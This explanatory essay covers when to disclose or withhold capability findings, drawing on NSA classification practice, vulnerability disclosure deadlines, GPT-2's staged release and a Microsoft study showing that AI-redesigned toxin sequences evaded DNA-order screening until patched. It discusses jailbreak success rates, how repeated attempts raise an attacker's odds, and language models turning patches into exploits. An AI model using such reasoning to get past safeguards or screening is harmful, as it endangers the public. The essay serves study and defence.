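# Disclosing or withholding findings that show how far an AI capability reaches

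## Why some findings are hidden and others reported

Researchers who test artificial intelligence systems sometimes find that a model can help with something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network or making a pathogen, or that the safeguards against such help fail. They must then decide how much of the finding to publish, and whom to tell about the rest. The decision covers the method itself, the degree of success (how often a method or model achieved its aim, such as 3 of 10 attempts) and the scale of effort (the money, time, staff, computing power or number of attempts behind the result). People act on such figures by repairing the weakness, copying the method, starting a rival programme or banning the system. Each of these is a countermeasure in the broad sense of an action someone takes because they learned of a capability.

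Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting an AI model that exploits a flaw in its safeguards, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a novel. *Red-teaming* means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses, and a red team working on a chatbot may spend most of its time looking for jailbreaks. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, that the safeguards are meant to prevent. Testers often run it with the safeguards switched off, because they want to know what the model could do for someone who had removed them.

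AI developers have argued publicly about whether to disclose or withhold findings about AI capabilities since at least 2019, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages. Two older professions settled on conflicting rules long before that. Intelligence agencies hide how well they are doing, while computer-security researchers report flaws to the firm that can fix them and publish afterwards.

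### What a success rate gives away

Signals intelligence (SIGINT) is the interception and reading of other people's communications. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) does this work. NSA's *Classification Guide for SIGINT Material Dating Prior to 1 January 1968* (2011) lists the material from August 1945 to the end of 1967 that the agency wanted to keep secret for more than fifty years, and gives a reason for each entry. One reason recurs almost word for word. If the material came out, NSA argued, foreign targets could adopt protections that they do not now use because they "simply do not appreciate how well their signals are currently being exploited". Foreign governments know that NSA exists and presumably assume that it listens, so the secret is how well it listens. Protection takes money and effort, and a government that thinks its traffic is mostly safe will not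 buy more of it.

According to the guide's entries on decrypts, which are messages that codebreakers have solved, a target that sees its old decrypts can tell how strong a cipher the agency could defeat at that date. If the target still builds ciphers on related principles, it can work out the minimum strength that would defeat the agency today, then build a stronger cipher or buy one from another supplier. It can do this without knowing how the codebreakers did their work. Suppose a foreign ministry runs two cipher systems and learns only that an agency reads 80 per cent of the traffic on one and 5 per cent on the other. The ministry would know which system to abandon even if it knew nothing about how the traffic was read. In the guide's first entry, NSA therefore classifies the number of messages collected from a given target, and the number decrypted, as CONFIDENTIAL at a minimum.

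The NSA has restricted information about the extent of its capabilities since its first years. In internal guidelines for its own classifiers, NSA (1954) required at least a SECRET marking on charts, manuals and personnel reports that indicated operational capacity or success. The bare fact of success against low-grade enemy military ciphers in the Second World War and Korea was also SECRET, even with no description of the methods. Anyone could know that the agency owned computers, but the "magnitude of effort" it put into them was CONFIDENTIAL. A general statement about the effectiveness of one intercept station was CONFIDENTIAL, while the effectiveness of the whole intercept organisation was SECRET. Staff could refer freely to codebreaking successes that official US action had already revealed, for example through the congressional investigation of Pearl Harbor.

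Budgets are sensitive for related reasons. *Classification of Intelligence Information*, an appendix to a longer work on US secrecy practice, lists an intelligence organisation's size and budget among the information the intelligence community normally classifies. It also notes that negating a technical collection system costs much less than developing and deploying one. A budget can help the target decide where to spend on countermeasures, because a jump in funding for one kind of interception suggests that the agency expects results there. Under the Department of Defense (DoD) rules that the appendix summarises, however, resource information stays unclassified unless it reveals some aspect of the intelligence mission and would jeopardise a particular function.

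When a finding concerns weapons or technology, another possible reader is a rival who wants the same capability. DoD's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) lists questions for officials who decide what to classify. They should consider whether stating "a particular degree of attained performance or capability" would spur a foreign nation to similar effort or to countermeasures, and whether other nations know how far the United States has advanced. They should also consider how much time and effort the result took, and whether it came from a concerted push or gradual development. A government considering a costly programme worries most that the money will buy nothing. Proof that someone else has succeeded removes much of that worry, and knowing the price lets the government judge whether it can afford to follow. DoD also has its officials consider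 making a performance figure known as a show of force, and ask whether classification could protect the information at all.

With AI systems, success rates and costs can also help an attacker decide whether to try, because attempts are cheap and anyone can repeat them. If one attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost of a success is *c/p*. At 3 successes in 10 and $100 an attempt, that is about $333. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 97 per cent for ten tries at *p* = 0.3. A patient attacker who needs only one success is therefore almost certain to get it, even at a rate that sounds unreliable. The two figures don't reveal the method, but they are useful to someone who has it or thinks they could find it.

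NSA wrote that when it has released a selected target's decrypts, it has already seen substantive changes in that target's use of cryptography. This is the only observed reaction it offers as evidence that targets respond in this way, and it gives no country, date or count. NSA was also arguing for keeping half-century-old papers closed. It assumed that targets still rely on descendants of their 1960s systems, which must be truer of some targets than of others, and it made exceptions, for example for reports on the parties to the Vietnam conflict. I would not give the anecdote much weight, but the inference is sound without it, provided the target can easily change its behaviour once it knows.

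### Telling the maker first

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means telling the maker of a product about a flaw privately, then publishing it once it is fixed or a set period has passed. The agreed period of silence is called the embargo. The oldest institution in the field is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The Pentagon's research agency set it up in late 1988, after the Morris worm had crippled thousands of machines on the early internet and their administrators had nobody to call. CERT/CC passed reports from finders to vendors, handled flaws that affected many vendors at once, and published advisories. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the institute's VINCE platform is the main disclosure tool of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and Gold Eagle, the new federal clearing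 house for flaws that AI models discover, also discloses through it.

Disclosure deadlines exist because the vendor pays to repair a flaw, while users bear the risk without knowing about it. If the finder promises silence until the vendor is ready, the vendor has little reason to hurry, and the silence protects users only from attackers who have not found the flaw themselves. If the finder publishes at once, attackers get the details before users have a fix. A date fixed in advance gives the vendor time to repair the flaw and a reason to finish before the details become public.

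Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the conventional wait before publishing a flaw's details. From 2021 it gave vendors up to 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the fix. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced the end of that arrangement in November 2026. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team now publishes the details on day 90 whether or not a patch exists. The wait falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. If attackers are already using the flaw against users, the wait is seven days. The team has granted five exceptions in twelve years, and Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) mentions the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown among them.

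Silvanovich attributed the change to large language models. They help attackers find flaws faster and make it more likely that several people find the same one. They also help attackers work out from a patch which flaw it fixes, so quickly that she treats the delay between patch and attack as zero. If there is no delay, staying silent for another month after the patch hides nothing and gives users a false sense of secrecy. Her team also now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, which is too many to negotiate over one by one.

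The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a similar argument that Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, had made earlier in the year. When he reported a flaw that let shoppers check out for zero dollars, the vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. With a language model's help, he turned published patches for React, a web framework, into a working attack in half an hour. He also cites a Linux flaw nicknamed Dirty Frag. Its finder, Hyunwoo Kim, had agreed a five-day embargo with the Linux distributions, but within hours other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it, before any distribution had a patch ready. Anand chose these few cases to support his argument, and duplicate reports about one shop do not give a general rate of rediscovery. The broken embargo is his strongest evidence,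 because defenders were relying on the secrecy when it failed.

Vendors objected to shorter deadlines, telling Project Zero that a sudden switch would expose unfixed flaws to attackers and that a harsh deadline could push them to fix its findings before more severe ones reported by others, according to Help Net Security. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* notes that Anthropic has shortened its own deadlines and quotes the researcher Marcus Hutchins, who warns that software maintainers will eventually burn out and give up. Supporters and critics of shorter deadlines both want flaws repaired but disagree about how many days to allow.

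Fixing flaws requires information, including some of the figures that an intelligence agency would keep secret. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reports a talk by Jay Gazlay, who oversees vulnerability management at CISA. He said that most flaws can safely be ignored and that he needs proof of a flaw's impact before he tells anyone to act. His team had used a frontier model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which only interrupted a service, into one that let an attacker run programs on the victim's machine. A defender who knew only that the flaw existed would have given it low priority.

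### One government with both interests

Governments also keep knowledge of software flaws and use it to spy. If the US government tells the vendor about a flaw, everyone's systems become safer, including the government's, but the government loses a way into other people's systems. It chooses between disclosure and secrecy through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where "equities" means the interests at stake. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it, and representatives of departments with different jobs, from the CIA to the Department of Commerce, decide whether to disclose it or keep it for use.

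The White House published the charter for this process on 15 November 2017, grouping the considerations into four categories. The defensive ones include how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find and exploit the flaw, how much harm would follow, and whether the vendor would produce a patch and users install it. Reviewers weigh these against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, and consider whether some other means would do the same job. The last two categories are the government's relations with industry and with foreign partners. Reviewers reconsider a decision to withhold after a year, as The Washington Times (2017) reported. If Silvanovich and Anand are right that rediscovery has become more likely, a withheld flaw is worth less to its holder and more dangerous to everyone else, and the balance should shift towards disclosure.

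Outsiders can't easily tell whether it has shifted. The only public count is in the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). In fiscal year 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public. Of these, 29 were first-time submissions and 10 were reconsiderations from earlier years, so the yearly review sometimes leads officials to disclose a flaw they had kept secret. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that the number of flaws submitted, and the number that agencies excluded from review, go to the congressional intelligence committees in a classified report. Without those numbers, 39 could be nearly everything the government held or a small part of it. The secrecy follows the NSA pattern, since the missing total would show how many ways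 the government has to break into systems.

ODNI also said it does not know how many of the 39 flaws vendors have patched, because the intelligence community does not collect that information. This gap is odd, since the defensive reason for disclosing a flaw is to get it fixed.

The WannaCry attack shows how withholding a finding can do harm. In 2017 the program struck computers in more than 150 countries, encrypting victims' files and demanding a ransom, and it briefly shut down parts of Britain's National Health Service. The Washington Times recounted that it exploited Microsoft flaws that the NSA had hoarded and that someone had then leaked online. Microsoft had released a patch about two months before the attack, so the attack hit machines whose owners had not installed it. If the NSA had reported the flaws earlier, those owners would have had more time to install the patch, though no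 one knows how many would have done so.

### What a finding contains and who receives it

People who argue over whether to "publish a capability" often have different things in mind. A finding has at least five parts, and its owner can release some without the others. The figures in the table are invented.

| Kind of content | Broken cipher | Software flaw | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a capability exists | An agency can read a ministry's cables | A browser has an unpatched flaw | Someone has got past a model's safeguards |
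| Degree of success | It reads 80 per cent of them | The attack works 9 times in 10 | The model complied in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Scale of effort | 40 analysts for two years | One hour of automated scanning | Two people, 600 prompts |
| Method | The mathematical weakness | Where the bug is and what triggers it | The trick behind the prompt |
| Working artefact | A program that decrypts | Exploit code | The prompt itself, ready to paste |

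Which part of a finding is most harmful to disclose depends on the case. A method that almost never works threatens few people, whereas a success rate alone can lead an agency to lose its source. Disclosing one part can also reveal another. A tiny scale of effort suggests that the method is simple, and an attacker with a language model can work out the method from a patch. Practice varies even for the least detailed part, that the capability exists. Project Zero publishes the vendor, the product and the report date soon after it reports a flaw, but withholds the technical details until the deadline. NSA treats the fact that it can collect certain very short radio signals as SECRET.

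Different readers need different parts of a finding. People who can repair the weakness need the method, usually the artefact, and enough information about its success to judge how urgent the repair is. Attackers want the artefact most, and can use success rates to choose among several. Rival developers or states may need to know only that the method works and roughly what it cost. Governments are harder to classify, because one government may use the same report to patch its own systems, exploit the flaw against someone else's, and restrict the product. The public can rarely repair anything, but it can stop using a product, press for rules, or check a company's claims about its own model. For checking those claims, a reported degree of success is more useful than an assurance. However, anything published for the public also reaches attackers and rivals.

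The usual compromise between disclosing and withholding a finding is tiered access, in which readers get different amounts of detail depending on who they are and why they need it. OpenAI proposed a version for critical flaws in widely used software after a two-month effort to deal with security holes in PHP, a language behind many websites. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes the plan. The software's maintainers would confirm the flaw and build a fix. Information would then go to affected organisations, and later to government agencies and a wider group of operators. How early an organisation was included would depend on its protective role, how long it needed to act, and whether it could handle sensitive material. Some participants would get only network logs showing signs of an attack, while others would get working exploit code. Each additional recipient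 could leak the information, and OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how to weigh that risk against the value of early warning.

### Whose countermeasure

Under one entry in the NSA guide, flaws in commercial security products are kept secret because disclosure "will allow commercial companies to fix those weaknesses". A fix would harm the NSA's eavesdropping, whereas a person who reports a jailbreak wants it fixed. Both may hold the same information, a weakness and a record of how reliably it can be exploited, and they are right to treat it differently. Before asking how much to reveal, the holder of a finding therefore has to ask who is likely to respond with a countermeasure and whether that countermeasure is welcome.

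Someone who finds a jailbreak should give the developer all the details, including the prompt and the success rate, because the developer can retrain the model or add a safety classifier, a separate AI system that blocks harmful requests or outputs. When the developer watches for misuse, however, its position is closer to the NSA's. Suppose its classifier catches 95 per cent of one kind of harmful request and 60 per cent of another. Customers and regulators have good reason to want both figures, but an attacker who sees them learns which kind to send, even without knowing how the classifier works, just as the foreign ministry learned which cipher to drop.

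Findings from dangerous-capability evaluations are harder to handle, because often no single patch exists. If a model can plan an attack on a power grid, its developer can restrict who uses it, grid operators can harden their systems, a government can forbid its release, and a competitor can conclude that its own next model should be able to do the same. A tester might welcome the restrictions and the hardening, have doubts about the ban, and dread the competitor's response. Reporting that the model succeeded in 7 of 10 trials would interest the competitor as well as persuade the grid operators to spend money.

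## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld its largest version. GPT-2 is a neural network that learned to predict the next word in a text, so it can continue whatever a user writes. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The company feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others online. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described the decision to withhold it as an "experiment in responsible disclosure". "Responsible disclosure" is an older name for coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

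OpenAI published GPT-2's test scores beside the previous records and, where it knew them, human scores. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, GPT-2 got 70.7 per cent right, against a previous record of 63.7 and more than 92 for people. On topics common in its training data, such as Brexit, it wrote a reasonable passage about half the time. OpenAI described the method in a technical paper and explained in a footnote that it had picked the web pages for training by following links with at least three points from users of the forum site Reddit. It let anyone download a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights, the parameter values that would let someone run the model without paying to train it.

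This is nearly the opposite of the NSA's practice with a broken cipher. OpenAI published how well the model performed and most of the method, but withheld the working model. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the result, but expected its policy to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

### Nine months of releases and studies

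| Date in 2019 | Largest public version (parameters) | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Large sets of sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | Technical report and a standard agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Code and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

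Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) gives the last date. OpenAI originally listed the smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. From May it also shared the unreleased versions with selected partners, a form of tiered access. By August, four universities and institutes were studying misuse, bias and detection.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, working with Cornell University, tested whether people believed GPT-2's news articles. In one group of readers, 72 per cent judged them credible, against 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had first picked the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure reflects human selection as well as the model's ability. Cornell later had people rate the credibility of text from three versions out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version, released in May, scored 6.07, the 774-million version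 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small gain between the last two as a reason to release the full model, which scored 0.84 points above the May version. That reasoning is weak, because a developer who compares each version only with the one before could release almost anything in small enough steps.

Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 by training it further on a narrower set of texts. The resulting versions wrote propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. This showed that an extremist group could do the same, but not that any had tried. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but that it could not know of every threat. The lack of strong evidence could mean that holding back the full model prevented some harm, or that few people wanted to misuse it.

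OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. The gap matters because people write most of the text online. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 posts are machine-written and that a detector judges 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It flags 950 machine-written posts and 4,950 human-written ones, so about five flags in six are wrong. OpenAI published the detector even though it knew that adversaries could use it to practise evasion.

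### The copies

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had publicly released a full-size model. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, described his attempt in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He had never worked with this type of model, and he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on it. A Google research programme lent him the processors for a week of training. In June he announced that he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

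Leahy changed his mind after other people argued with him, and his model also turned out to be far weaker than he had thought. *Addendum* compares his copy with GPT-2 by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. On one standard test GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his copy scored 109.47. Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but he had to guess at training settings that OpenAI had not published. He believed the faults were easy to fix, but the missing details had still kept a determined beginner from matching GPT-2, at least on his first try.

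Two master's students at Brown University, who also had no experience of language modelling, did better. They adapted the published code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported perplexities close to OpenAI's on most tests and a training cost of about $50,000 in rented computing. They released their weights between OpenAI's August release and its final one. They also released their training data, which they had rebuilt from OpenAI's description.

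Both projects partly support the charge that OpenAI invited copies by announcing a success and withholding the model. The Brown team said it started because OpenAI had not released the model, and it wanted to show that withholding was futile. Nobody would have had to rebuild the model if OpenAI had published it, but then everyone would have had the full version in February. The more useful comparison is with saying nothing, and there is less evidence that the announcement led to copies that silence would have prevented. GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of OpenAI's previous model, and other researchers had already predicted that more data and computing would improve results. By August the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2-style model of 8.3 billion parameters, which it could not have got by downloading OpenAI's weights. Some laboratories would probably have built such models without the announcement,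 though perhaps later.

The published scores gave people a reason to copy GPT-2, while the paper and Grover's code made it easy. OpenAI's policy still kept a full-size model from the public for at least six months. AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, treats the Brown project as proof that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have done the same. That is true, but Google had donated the students' computing power, and a spammer would probably have had to pay for it.

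### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

The GPT-2 dispute led Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), two researchers at the University of Oxford, to propose a general way of judging such decisions. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, they ask whether publishing a finding will, on balance, promote misuse or reduce it. They set aside the benefits of open science and the risks of proliferation, such as military instability, so their analysis does not count cases where a rival laboratory copies a model but never misuses it.

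Shevlane and Dafoe first consider what attackers would learn without the publication. If an attacker would make the discovery independently or get it from another attacker, publication adds little. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude an argument researchers often make, that another group will soon publish the same thing, because every group could use it to excuse its own publication. They tell researchers to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make.

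Attackers must also be able to use what they learn. Exploit code may be all they need, whereas a scientific paper may be useless without money and further expertise. Publication therefore most helps people in what the two authors call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The zone differs for each part of a finding. A new idea helps strong research groups, code helps weaker ones, and weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

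The same two considerations apply to defenders, who may already know of the danger or may be unable to act on a warning. Three more decide whether publication protects anyone:

- Resources: how many more people will look for a solution because of the publication.
- Effective solutions: whether a small change can remove the weakness, or whether it belongs to the basic design. If nobody can remove it, defenders may still be able to detect attacks.
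- Spread: whether one organisation can apply the solution for everyone, or whether millions of people must each change something.

Software flaws do well on these tests. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to rediscover a flaw. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and conceded that the only simple and fully effective remedy was to abandon master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Disclosure about nuclear weapons favours attackers even more, since the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

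Shevlane and Dafoe place much AI research closer to the locks. AI systems imitate people, so their misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice. Nobody can patch that habit, and giving it up would be burdensome. Automatic detection has limits. When Grover's developers ran its articles through their detector, those that passed were harder to catch, unless the detector could train on many of them. A detector for fake voices might also have to monitor everyone's calls. The defenders are also often large technology companies whose own researchers might have made the discovery anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They measured none of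 these effects, and their framework does not assign weights to the factors.

### A bug, a set of weights and a jailbreak

Shevlane and Dafoe's questions fit jailbreaks well, though they did not discuss the topic. The last column below concerns a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers and reaches users over the internet.

| Question | Software bug | GPT-2's weights | Jailbreak of a hosted model |
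|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, by searching the code | Skilled groups with computing power, within months | Often, since any user can experiment |
| Who can use it? | Attackers who can write an exploit; the vendor | Anyone able to run the program; detection researchers | Anyone who can paste a prompt; the developer |
| Who will work on a solution? | The vendor, and outsiders if the code is open | Universities and online platforms | Mainly the developer |
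| Does an effective solution exist? | Usually, a patch | Only partly, through detection | Only partly, through retraining or filters |
| Does the solution spread easily? | Yes, if users install updates | No, each platform must act | Yes, for everyone at once |

As with a software bug, one organisation can act on a private report of a jailbreak. The fix is also easier to deliver, because users of a hosted model don't have to install a patch, as WannaCry's victims did. But retraining may only make a jailbreak work less often, whereas a patch can remove a bug. If a developer cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 8 in 10 to 1 in 10, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts still has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Rewording the prompt may raise the rate again. The developer therefore needs to know the success rate before and after the repair, and outsiders cannot assume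 that a flaw is gone because the developer has responded.

These differences affect how long to wait before publishing. An embargo on a jailbreak can end when the vendor repairs the flaw, as with a software bug, though it may be unclear when the repair is good enough. Withholding GPT-2's weights had no such end point, because the weakness was readers' trust in fluent prose, which no vendor could repair. Aaron Gokaslan of the Brown team told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often wait only about a month, and criticised OpenAI for waiting much longer. But a month is useful in security because a vendor can write a patch in that time. OpenAI used its delay to measure the problem, and detection was still unreliable when it released the model.

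The answers change again if users can download a model and run it themselves. They can keep the old version after the developer releases a fixed one, so a jailbreak published against the old version may work indefinitely.

### Was the caution misplaced?

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that academics mostly considered the model nothing special and the coverage media hype. Howard made a case for release but said he was not ready to decide whether OpenAI should have released the model. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, at first supported openness by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one in full, he still supported openness but contradicted his earlier argument, saying that the models did carry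 dangers and that researchers needed open access to guard against them.

Grover's developers made this second argument more carefully. They built their model to write disinformation so that they could study it, and reasoned that malicious actors would build their own anyway. Access to large models helped detection research, since OpenAI found that detectors trained on a larger model's output were more accurate. But researchers can train a detector on a model's output without its weights, and OpenAI had released about 250,000 samples per model and setting in May. Even Grover's team gave the weights of its larger models only to researchers who asked by email, and waited several months before releasing them to everyone.

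Another objection was that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be useful in a disinformation campaign. This objection soon weakened because Grover and a model from Salesforce both accepted instructions such as a headline. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore advise researchers to judge the line of work a paper belongs to, including what others will build next, rather than the limits of one model.

OpenAI's supporters could cite other companies that also held back models. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, decided against releasing a large version of GPT-2, and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own generator. OpenAI completed its staged release in November, even though others had released larger models by then, because it wanted to give the field a full example of the process. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report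 from Stanford University, recommended that independent auditors examine models during a staged release. OpenAI had chosen its own partners, but the report proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing it if they publish unflattering results.

A staged release works only while the unreleased weights stay secret. Irene Solaiman, who had worked on GPT-2's release, noted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that some researchers still recommended the practice and others disputed it. She also described a failed attempt at staging in 2022. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days later.

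Text generators like GPT-2 are now cheap and common. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, describes how the engineer Andrej Karpathy made it possible to train the smallest GPT-2 in an hour and a half on one rented server. OpenAI published that version on the first day, so the $20 price is not comparable to Brown's $50,000 for the largest. Much larger models are free to download. The Brown students' dataset has outlasted the model they built it for. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported nearly 500,000 downloads of it a month.

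Developers still hold models back, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 decision at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, reconsidered that decision in an essay that Willison (2024) discusses in *GPT-2 five years later*. Clark compared predicting misuse to trading on a financial market, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. He warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, but still wanted governments to monitor AI capabilities more systematically, as OpenAI had recommended in 2019.

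## AI-designed proteins and the screening of DNA orders, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023 researchers at Microsoft found a weakness in the software that checks orders for synthetic DNA. A few companies could repair it, whereas no vendor could repair the weakness OpenAI was worried about when it held back GPT-2. The researchers told those companies privately, helped build a fix, and published the full study two years later.

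Laboratories that want to study a protein usually order the DNA that encodes it. According to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), short pieces can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world and gene-length ones in about a week. The same service could supply the gene for a toxin or part of a virus, so many suppliers check both the customer and the sequence. Their software compares each order with known sequences of concern and flags close matches. The industry began organising these checks in 2009, through what became the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), and the US health department issued recommendations in 2010.

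The software is good at recognising known dangerous sequences. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test by the US standards institute in which every screening tool caught more than 95 per cent of the dangerous sequences. But the software relies on resemblance to known sequences, so it can miss a dangerous protein whose sequence has been changed. AI design tools can propose a protein that differs in sequence from a known toxin but should still fold into the same shape, much as a paraphrase keeps a sentence's meaning but changes its words. Microsoft named its study the Paraphrase Project.

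### The test and its results

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at the company, whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxin so that screening would miss it. Wittmann generated thousands of versions of ricin as computer files. Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), two large DNA suppliers, agreed to run the designs through their screening software, and virtually all passed. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) counts four suppliers in this first round, but the participants name two.

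The researchers could not tell from ricin alone whether the problem was general, or whether a fix for ricin would work for other proteins. In a Microsoft podcast, they explained how they extended the test to 72 proteins: 62 toxins, mostly ones that governments already control, and 10 viral proteins. They predicted each design's shape by computer, then scored how realistic the design was and how closely it matched the original. Designs that scored well on both measures mattered most because they were the most likely to work.

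Wittmann and colleagues published the results in *Science* on 2 October 2025 as "Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools". Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports roughly 76,000 designs. Before the fix, the screening tools flagged nearly all the proteins in their original form but missed many of the redesigned ones. Some tools flagged barely any of the high-scoring designs. After the fix, the tools missed about 3 per cent.

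Nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. The 3 per cent is the share of computer designs that got past screening, and the share of working toxins that would get past it could be higher or lower.

### From two suppliers to the public

Twist and IDT learned of the weakness first, because Microsoft needed them to run the test. Horvitz then showed the results to a few trusted contacts, some in government. Greg McKelvey, a White House biosecurity official, brought the paper to the workshop and told him, "You probably don't want to distribute this." A White House official also called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, using the security term for a flaw that defenders do not yet know about.

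Horvitz took advice from Microsoft's security staff and modelled the repair on the work of a computer emergency response team such as CERT/CC. The group included Twist and IDT, which compete for DNA orders, and RTX BBN Technologies, Battelle and Aclid, which work on screening. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that weaknesses in screening software, unlike typical software bugs, tend to affect several tools at once. The group had a practical reason to cooperate, because a supplier that repaired only its own tool would have left a dangerous customer free to order from a competitor.

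According to Wittmann, the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two. That patch dealt with ricin, and the group had to check whether it would work for other proteins. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the partners spent ten months of the two-year confidential project developing ways to test the software and patches for it. In about July 2024 the group sent the rest of the IGSC a description of the weakness, details of the patch and directions to the updated software. The consortium now has more than 40 member companies and organisations in ten countries. Its chair, James Diggans of Twist, said members were grateful, but any member that used none of the patched tools had by then been exposed for about nine months without knowing it.

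*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, appeared in December 2024, about 14 months after the discovery. It left out much of the detail that *Science* published ten months later. Project Zero would normally have published the details within 120 days. The time needed for the repair explains only part of the difference. Wittmann said that the team drafted the paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent between a year and a half and two years working out what it could responsibly include.

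The researchers also considered how people would react. In Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Wittmann said that offering a solution helps to avoid a "knee-jerk reaction" against tools that also do good, and Jacob Beal of RTX BBN said his biggest worry was that people would overreact and try to shut everything down. In their view, disclosure could lead to a ban on protein design as well as an attack. Waiting for the patch before disclosing the findings made both less likely.

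### Access to the withheld data

The team consulted government agencies and biosecurity experts, who gave contradictory advice. Some argued that nobody can build defences without shared information, and others that the possible consequences are too serious to share any. RAND, which has drafted its own procedure for such decisions, notes that many institutions lack a systematic way to decide whether to disclose hazardous biological findings.

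*Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Its reviewers wanted some of the details the authors had held back. The authors proposed to publish more of the data in the paper and leave the most sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information.

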